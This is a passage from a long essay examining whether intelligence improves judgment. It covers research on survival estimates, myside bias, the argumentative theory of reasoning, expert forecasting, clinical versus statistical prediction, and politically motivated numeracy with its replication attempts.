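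Dawson adjusted for lifestyle, health and genetic differences in longevity, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), but these adjustments can only remove the differences that he measured. People with lower IQs also made larger errors in both directions, which is a better reason to think that the life tables don't explain the whole result. If these people were just reporting their shorter life expectancy correctly, they would look too pessimistic more often and too optimistic less often. A fairer test would compare people's answers with records of who died, for instance by calculating Brier scores.

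Another difficulty is that people who struggle with percentages may have more accurate beliefs than their answers suggest. Comerford (2021), in *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism*, argues that people can distort their beliefs when they translate them into percentages. Many respondents to such surveys answer 0, 50 or 100 percent, which *Who gets a mammogram amongst European women aged 50-69 years?* attributes to cognitive difficulties, citing earlier research on people over 70. Someone who answers 50 percent may mean "I don't know". When Dawson controlled for these three answers, the relationship between IQ and error weakened but did not disappear.

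### Mendelian randomization

Even a perfect measure of error would not show that low intelligence causes bad estimates. Illness, for example, could lower a person's test scores and also make their chance of survival harder to judge. Dawson tried to rule out such explanations with Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment, since chance determines which of a parent's variants a child receives and later illness doesn't change them.

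Each variant has a tiny association with IQ, so researchers add up many of them into a polygenic score. They then compare how strongly this score predicts IQ with how strongly it predicts errors. Suppose that people whose score is one standard deviation higher have an IQ that is 0.25 standard deviations higher and make errors that are 5 percent smaller. The estimated effect of a full standard deviation of IQ is then a 5 / 0.25 = 20 percent reduction in the size of errors.

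For this to be correct, the variants must predict IQ and must affect errors only through IQ. Also, nothing can influence both which variants people have and how large their errors are.

Family background could bias the result because parents pass on their genes and shape the home. Dawson controlled for the parents' education and occupation, but comparing siblings would be a stricter test because genetic differences between full siblings are due to chance.

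The variants may also affect errors other than through IQ. Genetic variants that predict education also predict how long people live, and variants that predict IQ may do the same. If so, they change people's true chance of survival, and therefore their apparent error against a life table, even if they don't affect judgment. In the example above, if 2 of the 5 percent arose this way, the effect of IQ would be 3 / 0.25 = 12 percent instead of 20. A small violation of the assumption can cause a large error in the estimate.

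Dawson says only that lower cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to biased assessments. He told Dolan he saw no reason the result should not hold for younger people or other kinds of probability, but had no evidence that it does.

### Expectations about money

Dawson's earlier study, *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023), compares the financial expectations of 36,312 people in the United Kingdom with what happened afterward, using annual measurements over a decade. It therefore doesn't depend on life tables. Compared with people of the lowest cognitive ability, those of the highest ability were 22 percent more likely to be realistic, 34.8 percent less likely to be too optimistic, and 53.2 percent more likely to be too pessimistic.

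These are relative changes. They would fit, for example, a group of low scorers of whom 46 percent were too optimistic, 40 percent realistic and 14 percent too pessimistic, and a group of high scorers with figures of 30, 49 and 21 percent. More able people made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were pessimistic. In the survival study, by contrast, people with higher IQs made smaller errors of both kinds.

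Part of the difference in optimism could come from what happened to people rather than from what they expected. If two people expect the same thing and the more able one then gets an unexpected promotion, that person will count as too pessimistic. If more able people have more such pleasant surprises, they will look more pessimistic, and less able people more optimistic, than they are.

People also have to act on accurate beliefs to benefit from them. Dawson told Dolan about early results from research with his doctoral student Yuyuan Wang. People with high IQs invested more for retirement if they expected to live longer, but people with low IQs showed no such relationship. If this holds up, intelligence may improve decisions by helping people act on their beliefs, as well as by making those beliefs more accurate. But people with little money to spare may be unable to save more, however long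 they expect to live.

### How much intelligence leaves unexplained

The main objection to this view is that even the strongest correlations between intelligence and rationality leave at least half the variance unexplained. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of .54 means that about 32 percent of people with above-average intelligence score below average on rationality. At .695, about 26 percent do.

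Intelligence can be the most important known source of good judgment even if it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Some of those unexplained differences are probably due to measurement error, without which the correlation of .695 would be higher. Other traits have explained little of the rest so far. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2008 study by West and colleagues in which thinking dispositions explained only another 3 percent of the variance in rationality beyond what university admission test scores explained.

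Another reply is that results for the whole population are weak evidence about differences among very able people. Only about 90 of Dawson's 3,946 participants would have an IQ above 130 if their scores followed the usual distribution. Several of his tests, such as naming objects and counting backward, were so easy that most people got full marks, so these tests can't distinguish able people from exceptionally able ones.

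Even if the genetic estimate is right and the same percentage improvement continues at high IQs, the absolute gains shrink as IQ rises. Going from an IQ of 70 to 85 would reduce the average error by 4.7 points, from 26.4 to 21.7. Going from 130 to 145 would reduce it by 2.1 points, from 12.1 to 10.0.

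## The view that intelligence mostly helps people defend what they already believe

According to the third view, people mostly use reasoning to argue for positions they already hold, without checking them. Greater intelligence then makes them better advocates, much as a better lawyer builds a stronger case whether or not the client is guilty. People often have a position to defend on political questions, but usually not when they estimate how long they will live.

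### Perkins's studies of everyday reasoning

David Perkins, of the Harvard Graduate School of Education, asked people to reason about issues such as a nuclear weapons freeze or public school funding. He picked issues on which anyone could find arguments for both sides from common knowledge. In a study published in 1985, people with higher IQs reasoned better overall, but most participants neglected the side they disagreed with. Education hardly helped, since each extra year was associated with only about a tenth of an additional argument.

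Perkins examined the role of intelligence more closely in a set of experiments that he wrote up in 1986 (Perkins (2019), in *Learning to reason*). In one of them, 20 high school students listed their thoughts on an issue. They were told to show what it is to think well about the question, not to persuade anyone. They still gave an average of 3.5 arguments for their own side and 0.7 against it. Their scores on a short vocabulary-based IQ test correlated at .53 with the number of arguments for their own side and at −.18 with the number against, though the second correlation is indistinguishable from zero in such a small group.

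Perkins reanalyzed data from 99 college, graduate and law students and found that intelligence had a correlation of .37 with the number of arguments they gave for their own side and −.08 with the number they gave for the other side. He concluded that the more intelligent students had "invested their intelligence in buttressing their own case". A 1991 chapter by Perkins and two colleagues reported a similar pattern. But in a separate group of 36 high school students, intelligence was not reliably related to either number, and Perkins could not explain the difference.

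Part of the .37 correlation may come from combining three different groups. The law students gave an average of 4.1 arguments for their own side and the college freshmen gave 2.4, while both groups gave an average of 0.9 against it. If the law students also had higher IQ scores, as seems likely at a prestigious law school, the combined data would show Perkins's pattern even if intelligence made no difference within each group.

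An interviewer also asked the first 20 students general questions that pressed them to develop both sides, without giving them any information about the issue. The students came up with another 4.9 arguments against their own position on average, seven times as many as they had given unprompted. The correlation between IQ and the number of arguments for the other side was now .40, although with only 20 students this could still be due to chance. Stanovich's model predicts a positive correlation here, because the interviewer directed the students to consider the other side.

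The students' opinions changed much less than their lists. Only three of the 20 changed sides, and students with higher IQs were less likely to change their minds and tended to become more confident. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that intelligence makes people more open to evidence, because it concerns what the students believed, not just what they wrote. But the evidence is weak, because Perkins calculated dozens of correlations on a very small group and some would look impressive by chance.

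### The argumentative theory

In their 2011 paper *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose an explanation for this kind of one-sidedness. They argue that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments, whereas most people assume it is to improve their own knowledge and decisions.

The theory starts from the fact that people learn a great deal from each other but can also mislead each other. Listeners who don't trust a claim will want reasons for it, so a speaker who can supply reasons will persuade more people. A listener who can tell good reasons from bad ones will be fooled less often. If reasoning evolved to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments, people should be biased when they produce arguments, because a speaker who wants to convince someone has little use for arguments against the claim. They should be more careful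 when they evaluate other people's arguments, especially for conclusions they disagree with.

The theory also explains why people are often satisfied with weak arguments of their own. Starting with whatever comes to mind and improving it if the listener objects is easier than working out in advance what will convince that particular listener.

Mercier and Sperber's theory is less pessimistic than the lawyer comparison suggests. *Natural born arguers*, a summary of the theory in a journal for educational psychologists, describes argument as essentially cooperative, because it works only if people listen and are ready to change their minds. The theory also doesn't imply that more intelligent people are more biased. Intelligence could make people better both at arguing for their own views and at judging other people's arguments. The effect on their beliefs would then depend on how often they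 hear from people who disagree.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

To test the asymmetry, researchers need people to judge the same argument twice, once as their own and once as somebody else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to do this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 Americans five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain their choices. The participants then saw each problem again, along with their own answer and another answer and explanation that supposedly came from a different participant, and could change their minds.

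On four of the problems, the reminder was true, and the researchers had written the other explanation themselves. On the fifth, the reminder falsely attributed a different answer to the participant, and the answer and explanation presented as another participant's were the participant's own. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of their arguments for right ones, so they were not simply dismissing whatever they thought a stranger had written.

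A second experiment, with 174 people, added a first step in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer. They then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. Of the 86 people in the main analysis, 67 kept their first answer. Participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer (24 percent) as a wrong one (20 percent), so writing the argument did not help them find their mistakes. When they later saw their own arguments presented as a stranger's, they rejected 69 percent of those for wrong answers and 43 percent of those for right ones.

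The proportion of right answers rose from 41 to 62 percent in the first experiment, but this exaggerates how well people evaluated the arguments. One of the two answers on the screen was always right, and the analysis left out the few people who chose a third, so someone guessing at random between the two would have been right half the time. The difference between 66 and 41 percent is better evidence because random guessing would not produce it, although some people may have recognized the right answer without paying much attention to the argument.

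Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted a great deal. The source did not seem to affect how they evaluated the arguments, which counts against another possible explanation, that people are just harsher on strangers. According to the theory, their evaluation depends on whether they already agree with the conclusion. In the trick, the false reminder made people believe that they disagreed with their own argument.

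A greater difficulty is that the analysis excluded participants who said they had noticed the switch. In the first experiment, 53 percent said so, including 64 percent of those who had solved the problem but only 41 percent of those who had not. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* suggests that some of those who missed the switch may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. The experiments therefore provide the least information about the best reasoners, and because Trouche and colleagues did not measure intelligence, the results can't show whether the asymmetry grows or shrinks with ability.

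### The bias blind spot

People who find flaws in other people's reasoning more easily than in their own will tend to think of bias as something other people have. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich studied how it relates to intelligence. Participants read short descriptions of biases such as base-rate neglect, then rated how prone they and the average person were to each one.

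In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), participants rated themselves as less prone than others to every bias in the study. This gap was larger among people who scored higher on the SAT (a US college admission test), Frederick's bat-and-ball test, and questionnaires about open-minded thinking and the enjoyment of thinking.

West and colleagues gave participants some bias tasks to check whether those with higher scores were right to think they were less biased than average. Performance on the tasks was mostly unrelated to ability or to the size of the blind spot, so the more able participants had little basis for that belief.

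Later evidence is less consistent. In 2015 Scopelliti and colleagues found no relationship between the blind spot and verbal SAT scores, and a small negative one with math scores. They asked about social biases, such as taking credit for successes and blaming failures on circumstances, which could explain the difference. Both studies also used self-reported SAT scores. People who exaggerate their scores may also exaggerate their objectivity, which would make the two correlate even if ability played no role. Frederick's test avoids this problem because participants took the test themselves.

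Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants read that people in general show a bias, so anyone who believes the description has a reason to rate the average person as biased but learns much less about their own bias. In an experiment with 653 Canadians and Americans, participants gave others an average rating of 4.7 on a seven-point scale and themselves 4.2. About 74 percent rated others above the midpoint, but they were evenly split on themselves, and their ratings of themselves varied more. The researchers had predicted both results from this explanation.

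It could also explain the link with ability. If more able people take in the description better, they will rate the average person as more biased, and their blind spot will look larger even if they don't rate themselves as less biased. Earlier studies had not examined how ability relates to each rating separately, so they could not rule this out.

### Failing to reduce bias and increasing it

The New Yorker covered the 2012 study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the new yorker article on cognitive biases* objected that the study did not show that smart people are more susceptible to biases. The study's title claimed only that cognitive sophistication "does not attenuate" the blind spot, and the paper noted that more able people are less prone to most other biases.

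A correlation of about zero between intelligence and a bias means that more intelligent people are about as biased as others. A positive correlation means that they are more biased, and raising someone's intelligence might then make their judgment worse. Studies by Stanovich and his colleagues mostly support a correlation near zero for myside bias. There is less evidence that intelligence increases bias, and it consists of Perkins's correlations, the bias blind spot and some disputed experiments on numeracy and politics.

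How researchers count arguments can affect which claim a study appears to support. Suppose one person gives three arguments for their own side and one against, and a more able person gives six and two. The gap between the two sides is four for the more able person and two for the other, so the more able person looks more biased. But 75 percent of each person's arguments favor their own side, which suggests that the more able person is equally biased and just gave more arguments. Toplak and Stanovich measured the gap in their 2003 study and still found no correlation with ability. This is better evidence against the second claim than a zero correlation with the percentage would have been, because measuring the gap tends to make people who write more look more biased.

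Intelligence could do harm even if only the first claim is true, because someone who is as biased as everyone else but argues better will convince more people, including when the arguer is wrong.

### Does skill at arguing expose weak arguments?

The main objection to this view is that finding arguments and finding flaws in them take much the same skill. Someone who can think of six reasons for a policy can probably also see what is wrong with some of them. Perkins's more intelligent students were somewhat better at judging which of their points were relevant to the question. If this skill grows with intelligence, more intelligent people should more often notice that their own case is weak and give it up.

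Defenders of the argumentative theory can reply that people rarely use the skill on themselves. The participants in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment could detect many of their own bad arguments, but only once they thought someone else had written them. In practice, another person has to point out the flaws, and that person needs a different view, because people tend to be lenient about arguments for conclusions they share. A research group whose members all favor the same theory could miss an obvious problem with it, even if they are brilliant.

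Perkins's results suggest that a critic is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient. General questions were enough to make students think of arguments against their own position. He also tested a four-week course that taught high school students to look for such arguments, and the average number they gave rose from 1.2 to 2.3. Two of the classes differed in IQ but not reliably in how much they improved. But the course had taught exactly what the test measured, so the students may have written what they knew the researchers wanted.

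High school students in a two-semester debate class had their arguments criticized often, and their instruction emphasized both sides of each issue. By the end, they gave about one more argument for their own side than before, but no more arguments against it. Debaters are trying to win, so they can learn to answer objections without asking whether the objections are right.

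## The view that good judgment comes from practice and feedback

According to the fourth view, people judge well mainly when they have made many similar judgments and soon learned how each one turned out. They need to see the outcomes because that is the only way to find out whether a prediction was right. On this view, the setting matters more than the person's intelligence, so the same person can judge very well in one job and badly in another.

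### When to trust an expert's intuition

Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who had expected to disagree, gave the best-known account of this view. Klein studied professionals who made impressive decisions under pressure, while Kahneman studied errors, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

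In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein concluded that an expert's intuition can be trusted only when the situation contains regularities that a person could learn and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. They treat intuition as recognition. An expert can recognize a dangerous building without being able to list the signs, much as a child recognizes a dog.

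Klein and two colleagues found in 1986 that fire crew commanders rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. If it didn't, they adapted it or tried the next plan that came to mind. One plan is often enough because burning buildings tend to show early signs of collapse, and an experienced commander has seen many fires and how they turned out. The same commander's intuition would be less trustworthy in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports, which few firefighters have experienced.

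Stock pickers get plenty of practice, and prices give them feedback every day, but they can learn little from it. If public information showed that a stock was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Some stock pickers will do well by chance and mistake their luck for skill. Poker players can't know the next card, but they can still learn which bets pay off over many hands, so uncertainty alone doesn't prevent learning.

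Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he infected them and his predictions came true.

This account is weakened because Kahneman and Klein sometimes judge how regular a field is by how well its experts do. They take the failure of political experts as a sign that nobody can forecast politics over the long term. If they treat every failure as evidence that the field is irregular, no failure can count against the theory. A fair test needs a separate measure of regularity, such as how well a statistical formula predicts the same events.

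### Weather forecasters

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programs in which weather forecasters stated probabilities for rain and for high and low temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could give well-calibrated probabilities. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, place weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professional groups studied, along with professional bridge players. They attribute the forecasters' calibration to their habit of making explicit predictions and revising them in response to clear, timely feedback.

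A forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 days in a year can check by the end of that year whether it rained on 30 of them. Someone who makes two five-year predictions a year about foreign governments would need 50 years to make 100 predictions, and another five to check the last one.

Political experts, who get much less feedback, are badly calibrated. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied a large group of them. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, about 15 percent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 percent of the events they considered certain did not. The experts were overconfident because they hadn't learned how little they could predict. The difficulty of predicting politics doesn't fully explain their poor calibration, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which governments will fall.

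Weather forecasters have advantages besides feedback, however, such as computer forecasts to consult before making their own. The volunteers who later forecast world events in the US intelligence tournament are a closer comparison. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that these volunteers were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, and suggest that competing for accuracy was one reason. But some of the volunteers also had training or worked in teams, and they were an able group to begin with.

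### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock's study ran for almost 20 years, and he published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people whose work involved forecasting, including political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Collins reports in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. Tetlock promised them anonymity and collected about 28,000 predictions.

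Each question had three possible outcomes. For example, economic growth could be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each one seemed. Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't.

Suppose 30 percent of governments fall within a certain period. A forecaster who gives every government a 30 percent chance of falling is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Another forecaster gives half the governments a 60 percent chance and the rest no chance. If 60 percent of the first half fall and none of the others do, this forecaster is just as well calibrated and discriminates much better. The average Brier scores would be 0.42 for the first forecaster and 0.24 for the second.

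Gardner and Tetlock and Collins describe how the experts compared with other ways of forecasting:

| Compared with | The average expert was |
|---|---|
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | much more accurate |
| Giving each outcome an equal chance | slightly more accurate |
| A rule that recent trends will continue | slightly less accurate |
| Formal statistical models | much less accurate |

The models' success counts against the claim that political events are unpredictable, and it would be more accurate to call them hard to predict. The models could only do well if the past contained some regularities, which the experts failed to use. Kahneman and Klein allow for this, saying that some regularities are too weak for people to learn but strong enough for a formula to use.

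The study may also make experts look worse than they are. Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and offered only plausible answers, which helps anyone who guesses. The experts would have beaten guessing by more if some questions had included silly options, such as growth of a million percent. They also had little incentive to try hard, since nobody would learn who had done badly.

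More experienced experts were no more accurate, and experts did no better in their own field than outside it. Gardner and Tetlock write that an attentive reader of a good newspaper would gain almost no accuracy from a doctorate, a professorship or even a Nobel Prize. Restriction of range probably explains part of this, because nearly everyone in the study was highly educated. The undergraduates did poorly, which suggests that some knowledge helps a good deal but that more soon stops helping. Credentials are only a rough guide to intelligence, so the study is indirect evidence about whether more intelligent experts forecast better.

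### Foxes and hedgehogs

Thinking style did predict accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply one favorite theory to many subjects and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes combine ideas from many different sources and more often say "maybe". Hedgehogs did worse than guessing, while foxes did slightly better than guessing and sometimes slightly better than the rule that trends continue.

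One reason is that hedgehogs learned less from surprises. Tetlock worked out how far each expert should have revised a belief after an unexpected result, given the odds the expert had stated beforehand. According to Collins, foxes revised their beliefs by 59 percent of that amount and hedgehogs by 19 percent. If confidence in a theory should have fallen from 80 to 50 percent, a typical fox's would have fallen to about 62 percent and a typical hedgehog's to about 74.

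Experts could explain away a failed prediction by saying that the event had almost happened or would still happen later. A willingness to admit mistakes protects against such excuses, but credentials don't, because more knowledge makes the excuses easier to find. This is presumably why experts' thinking style predicted their accuracy better than their credentials did.

The fox's style can also lead experts to find too many scenarios plausible. Tetlock asked some experts to estimate the probabilities of many detailed scenarios for Quebec's possible separation from Canada. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes.

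The difference between foxes and hedgehogs is hard to explain by the setting alone, because both groups forecast the same kinds of events with the same poor feedback. Feedback improves judgment only if people accept it, and some people accept it more readily than others.

### Judgment compared with formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The professionals and the formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the professionals had.

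Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than professionals on average. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in 8, with no real difference in the other 65.

A 1970 study by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg helps explain why. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales and built a formula from those weights to judge new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. The formula used no knowledge that the clinician lacked, but it gave the same answer whenever the profile was the same, while people often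 judge the same case differently when they see it again.

Statisticians fit most prediction formulas to records of what happened to hundreds of people, while a clinician may never hear what became of a former patient. This further advantage of the formulas supports the view that feedback matters. But Goldberg built his formulas only from the clinicians' own judgments, so his result shows that consistency also matters. More intelligent clinicians might be more consistent, and comparing formulas with the average clinician can't rule that out.

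Formulas have the largest advantage when the signs are weak. Kahneman and Klein know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians overlooked a strong sign that a formula used. Building a formula also requires many similar cases with measurable outcomes, so formulas are little help with unprecedented problems.

### Do abler people learn faster?

People who consider intelligence the main source of good judgment can accept all of this and still object that more intelligent people learn faster from the same feedback. Kahneman and Klein partly agree. They write that some people develop skilled intuitions more quickly than others, and that not every dedicated chess player becomes a grandmaster. But they attribute this to talent, which may be specific to chess or firefighting rather than a matter of general intelligence.

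Suppose two new forecasters are each off by an average of 30 percentage points, and each month of feedback removes 20 percent of the remaining error for the faster learner and 10 percent for the slower one. After five months their errors are about 10 and 18 points, and after twenty months they are less than 1 and about 4. The faster learner's lead shrinks from 8 points to 3. Without feedback, both would still be off by 30 points. Researchers could therefore find that ability matters a lot, a little or not at all, depending on how much feedback people have had.

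More able people also tend to end up in better settings. The Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the tournament, picked the top 2 percent of its forecasters each year and put them in elite teams, where they did extremely well. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how well ordinary forecasters would have done if they had been given the same label and teammates. An experiment could separate ability from setting by giving feedback to a random half of the participants and checking whether it helped the more able ones most.

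Selection can't explain everything, though. Most of Tetlock's political experts had doctorates, so they had also been through a demanding selection, but they were much more overconfident than weather forecasters.

### Judgment without feedback

If people need feedback to improve, ability alone should add little where feedback is slow or absent. Some evidence counts against a strong version of this prediction. People can't find out how long they will live in time to revise their estimates, yet in Dawson's survey of older people in England, those with higher IQs made smaller errors. However, comparing estimates with life tables is an imperfect way to measure accuracy, and people can also learn about lifespans from relatives and published averages.

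Experts on nuclear weapons may have used related knowledge in the same way. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, analyzed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

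*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead was larger for more distant forecasts. None of the forecasters could have practiced on a series of 25-year forecasts and checked the results.

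These scores are less impressive than they look, because few countries ever seek nuclear weapons and many are easy to rule out. A good ranking also doesn't require good calibration. The study compared people by expertise, not intelligence, so it shows only that knowledge of earlier cases can partly make up for missing feedback.

The prediction that intelligence alone adds little to accuracy is therefore most plausible for questions that have no close precedent and whose answers nobody will see for years, because a more intelligent person has no more outcomes to learn from than anyone else. The choice between strategies for AI alignment may be such a question.

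## Whether higher ability widens political disagreement about evidence

Under competing views of intelligence, we should expect different results when people in opposite political camps read the same evidence. If intelligence is the main source of good judgment, more able people should read the evidence correctly whichever side it favors, and the gap between the camps should shrink as ability rises. If intelligence has no effect on myside bias, as Stanovich and his colleagues found, the gap should stay about the same. If intelligence mostly helps people defend what they already believe, the gap should grow.

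### The skin-cream problem

The best-known evidence that the gap grows comes from Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his three co-authors asked people to interpret a fictional experiment on a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used the cream for two weeks and others did not. With the numbers that *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives for this type of problem, the results look like this:

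| Patients who | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether patients who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than patients who did not.

Patients who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who did not. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better (75 percent), compared with 107 of the 128 who did not (84 percent). The raw counts make the cream look effective, because far more of its users got better than got worse (223 against 75) and more patients got better with it than without it (223 against 107). Those counts are misleading because the two groups differ in size. In another version, the researchers swapped the two column headings so that, with the same numbers, the cream helped.

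Two other versions used the same table for a question about gun control. The rows separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns in public from cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had seen crime rise or fall. The arithmetic was the same, but many Americans have strong opinions on whether such bans work.

In the spring of 2013, 1,111 American adults took part online, and each saw only one of the four versions. They also took a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it carefully. The test included the three questions from Frederick's bat-and-ball test, so it overlaps with intelligence but covers only part of it.

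Overall, 59 percent of participants answered incorrectly, which is worse than chance. The researchers had picked numbers for which both obvious comparisons give the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75 percent were right about the skin cream but only 57 percent were right about gun control.

Kahan and colleagues compared people whose political side the correct answer favored with people whose side it hurt. Using a statistical model, they estimated that among people who answered 3 numeracy test questions correctly, the first group was 25 percentage points more likely to be right, and that this gap grew to 45 points among people who answered 7 correctly. In the skin cream version of the problem, politics made no meaningful difference at either level of numeracy.

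The most numerate people were thus the most divided, but they were not less accurate than the rest. The gap grew because numeracy helped people much more when the right answer suited their side:

| Advantage of high over low numeracy, in percentage points | Right answer suits their side | Right answer hurts their side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

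Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people stopping once they reach an answer they like. Suppose a liberal sees a table in which the ban reduced crime, but the raw counts make it look as if crime rose. She dislikes that answer, so she looks again and, if she is good with numbers, finds the mistake. If the table instead shows that the ban increased crime, the raw counts make it look as if crime fell. She likes that answer, so she doesn't check it, even if she is good with numbers.

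They also argue that this behavior is rational in one sense. One citizen's opinion about gun control will not change the law, but a citizen who disagrees with their group can lose friends or even work. Defending the group's position may therefore serve a person's goals even when it leads to beliefs that don't fit the evidence.

The study's main weakness is that its estimates are imprecise. The 20-point increase in the gap has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4. Only about a tenth of the participants scored 7 or more on numeracy, which leaves roughly 14 people for each combination of version and political side. The estimate for highly numerate people therefore depends heavily on the model.

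### Later tests

Most attempts to repeat the finding have not succeeded. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) classify ten earlier studies as one successful replication, six failures and three mixed results. In the successful one, *I'll See It When I Believe It*, Nurse and Grant (2019) gave Australians a version about climate change.

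Three studies did not find that numeracy widens political disagreement about evidence, but their results differ. Baker and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, found that people favored their own side to a similar extent at all levels of numeracy. In a Swedish experiment on refugees and crime, with about 1,000 participants, Lind and colleagues found that numeracy somewhat reduced this bias. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on all of them, so there was no partisan gap for numeracy to widen.

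Persson and colleagues published a large replication in 2021. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the result they want. Stagnaro and colleagues classify the results as mixed, while other researchers describe the study as a failure to replicate. These descriptions differ partly because the original study made several claims. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, cite Persson's study as confirming that people do worse on political versions of a problem than on neutral ones, which can be true even if the gap does not grow with numeracy.

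Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters did not accept the early failures to replicate their finding. A 2017 guest post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, questioned whether one of these studies was a convincing replication, since its authors had been testing a way to reduce bias. Kahan and Peters also argued that small samples of easily recruited people would not represent typical Americans and so might miss the effect.

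Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the US population, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was suitable. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as in the original study.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their political side. More numerate people were also more accurate, by almost the same amount whether the correct answer suited their side (a coefficient of .111) or not (.110). The political gap was therefore about as wide among people who were good with numbers as among people who were not.

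On gun control, the original topic, the gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and 2 points among those above it. This is the opposite of Kahan's pattern, although the difference could be due to chance. Only about 470 people read the gun control table, fewer than in the original study, so the combined result for all five topics is more trustworthy. The taxation result was closest to Kahan's pattern, but it could also be due to chance.

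Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, had 504 people in the United Kingdom rate news messages. The relationship between political bias and scores on tests of cognitive reflection was probably small, and higher scores more likely went with less bias than with more.

Experiments by Gustafsson and colleagues help explain why the gap exists, though they were not designed to test whether numeracy widens it. Participants used a table to judge whether Muslim prayer rooms in German towns increased support for extremism, then saw the same table again with help. In the first experiment, with 974 people, instructions on how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers added the percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop, because participants in both experiments saw the table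 twice. Many people apparently rely on what they already believe when the arithmetic is too much trouble, but accept an unwelcome answer when it is easy to see.

### When favoring a prior belief is rational

In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a problem that these experiments share. Political opponents differ not only in what they want to be true but also in what they already believe (their prior beliefs). Someone with good reasons to think that gun bans work should be more suspicious of a study that finds the opposite, just as a physicist should check for timing errors before believing that something has traveled faster than light.

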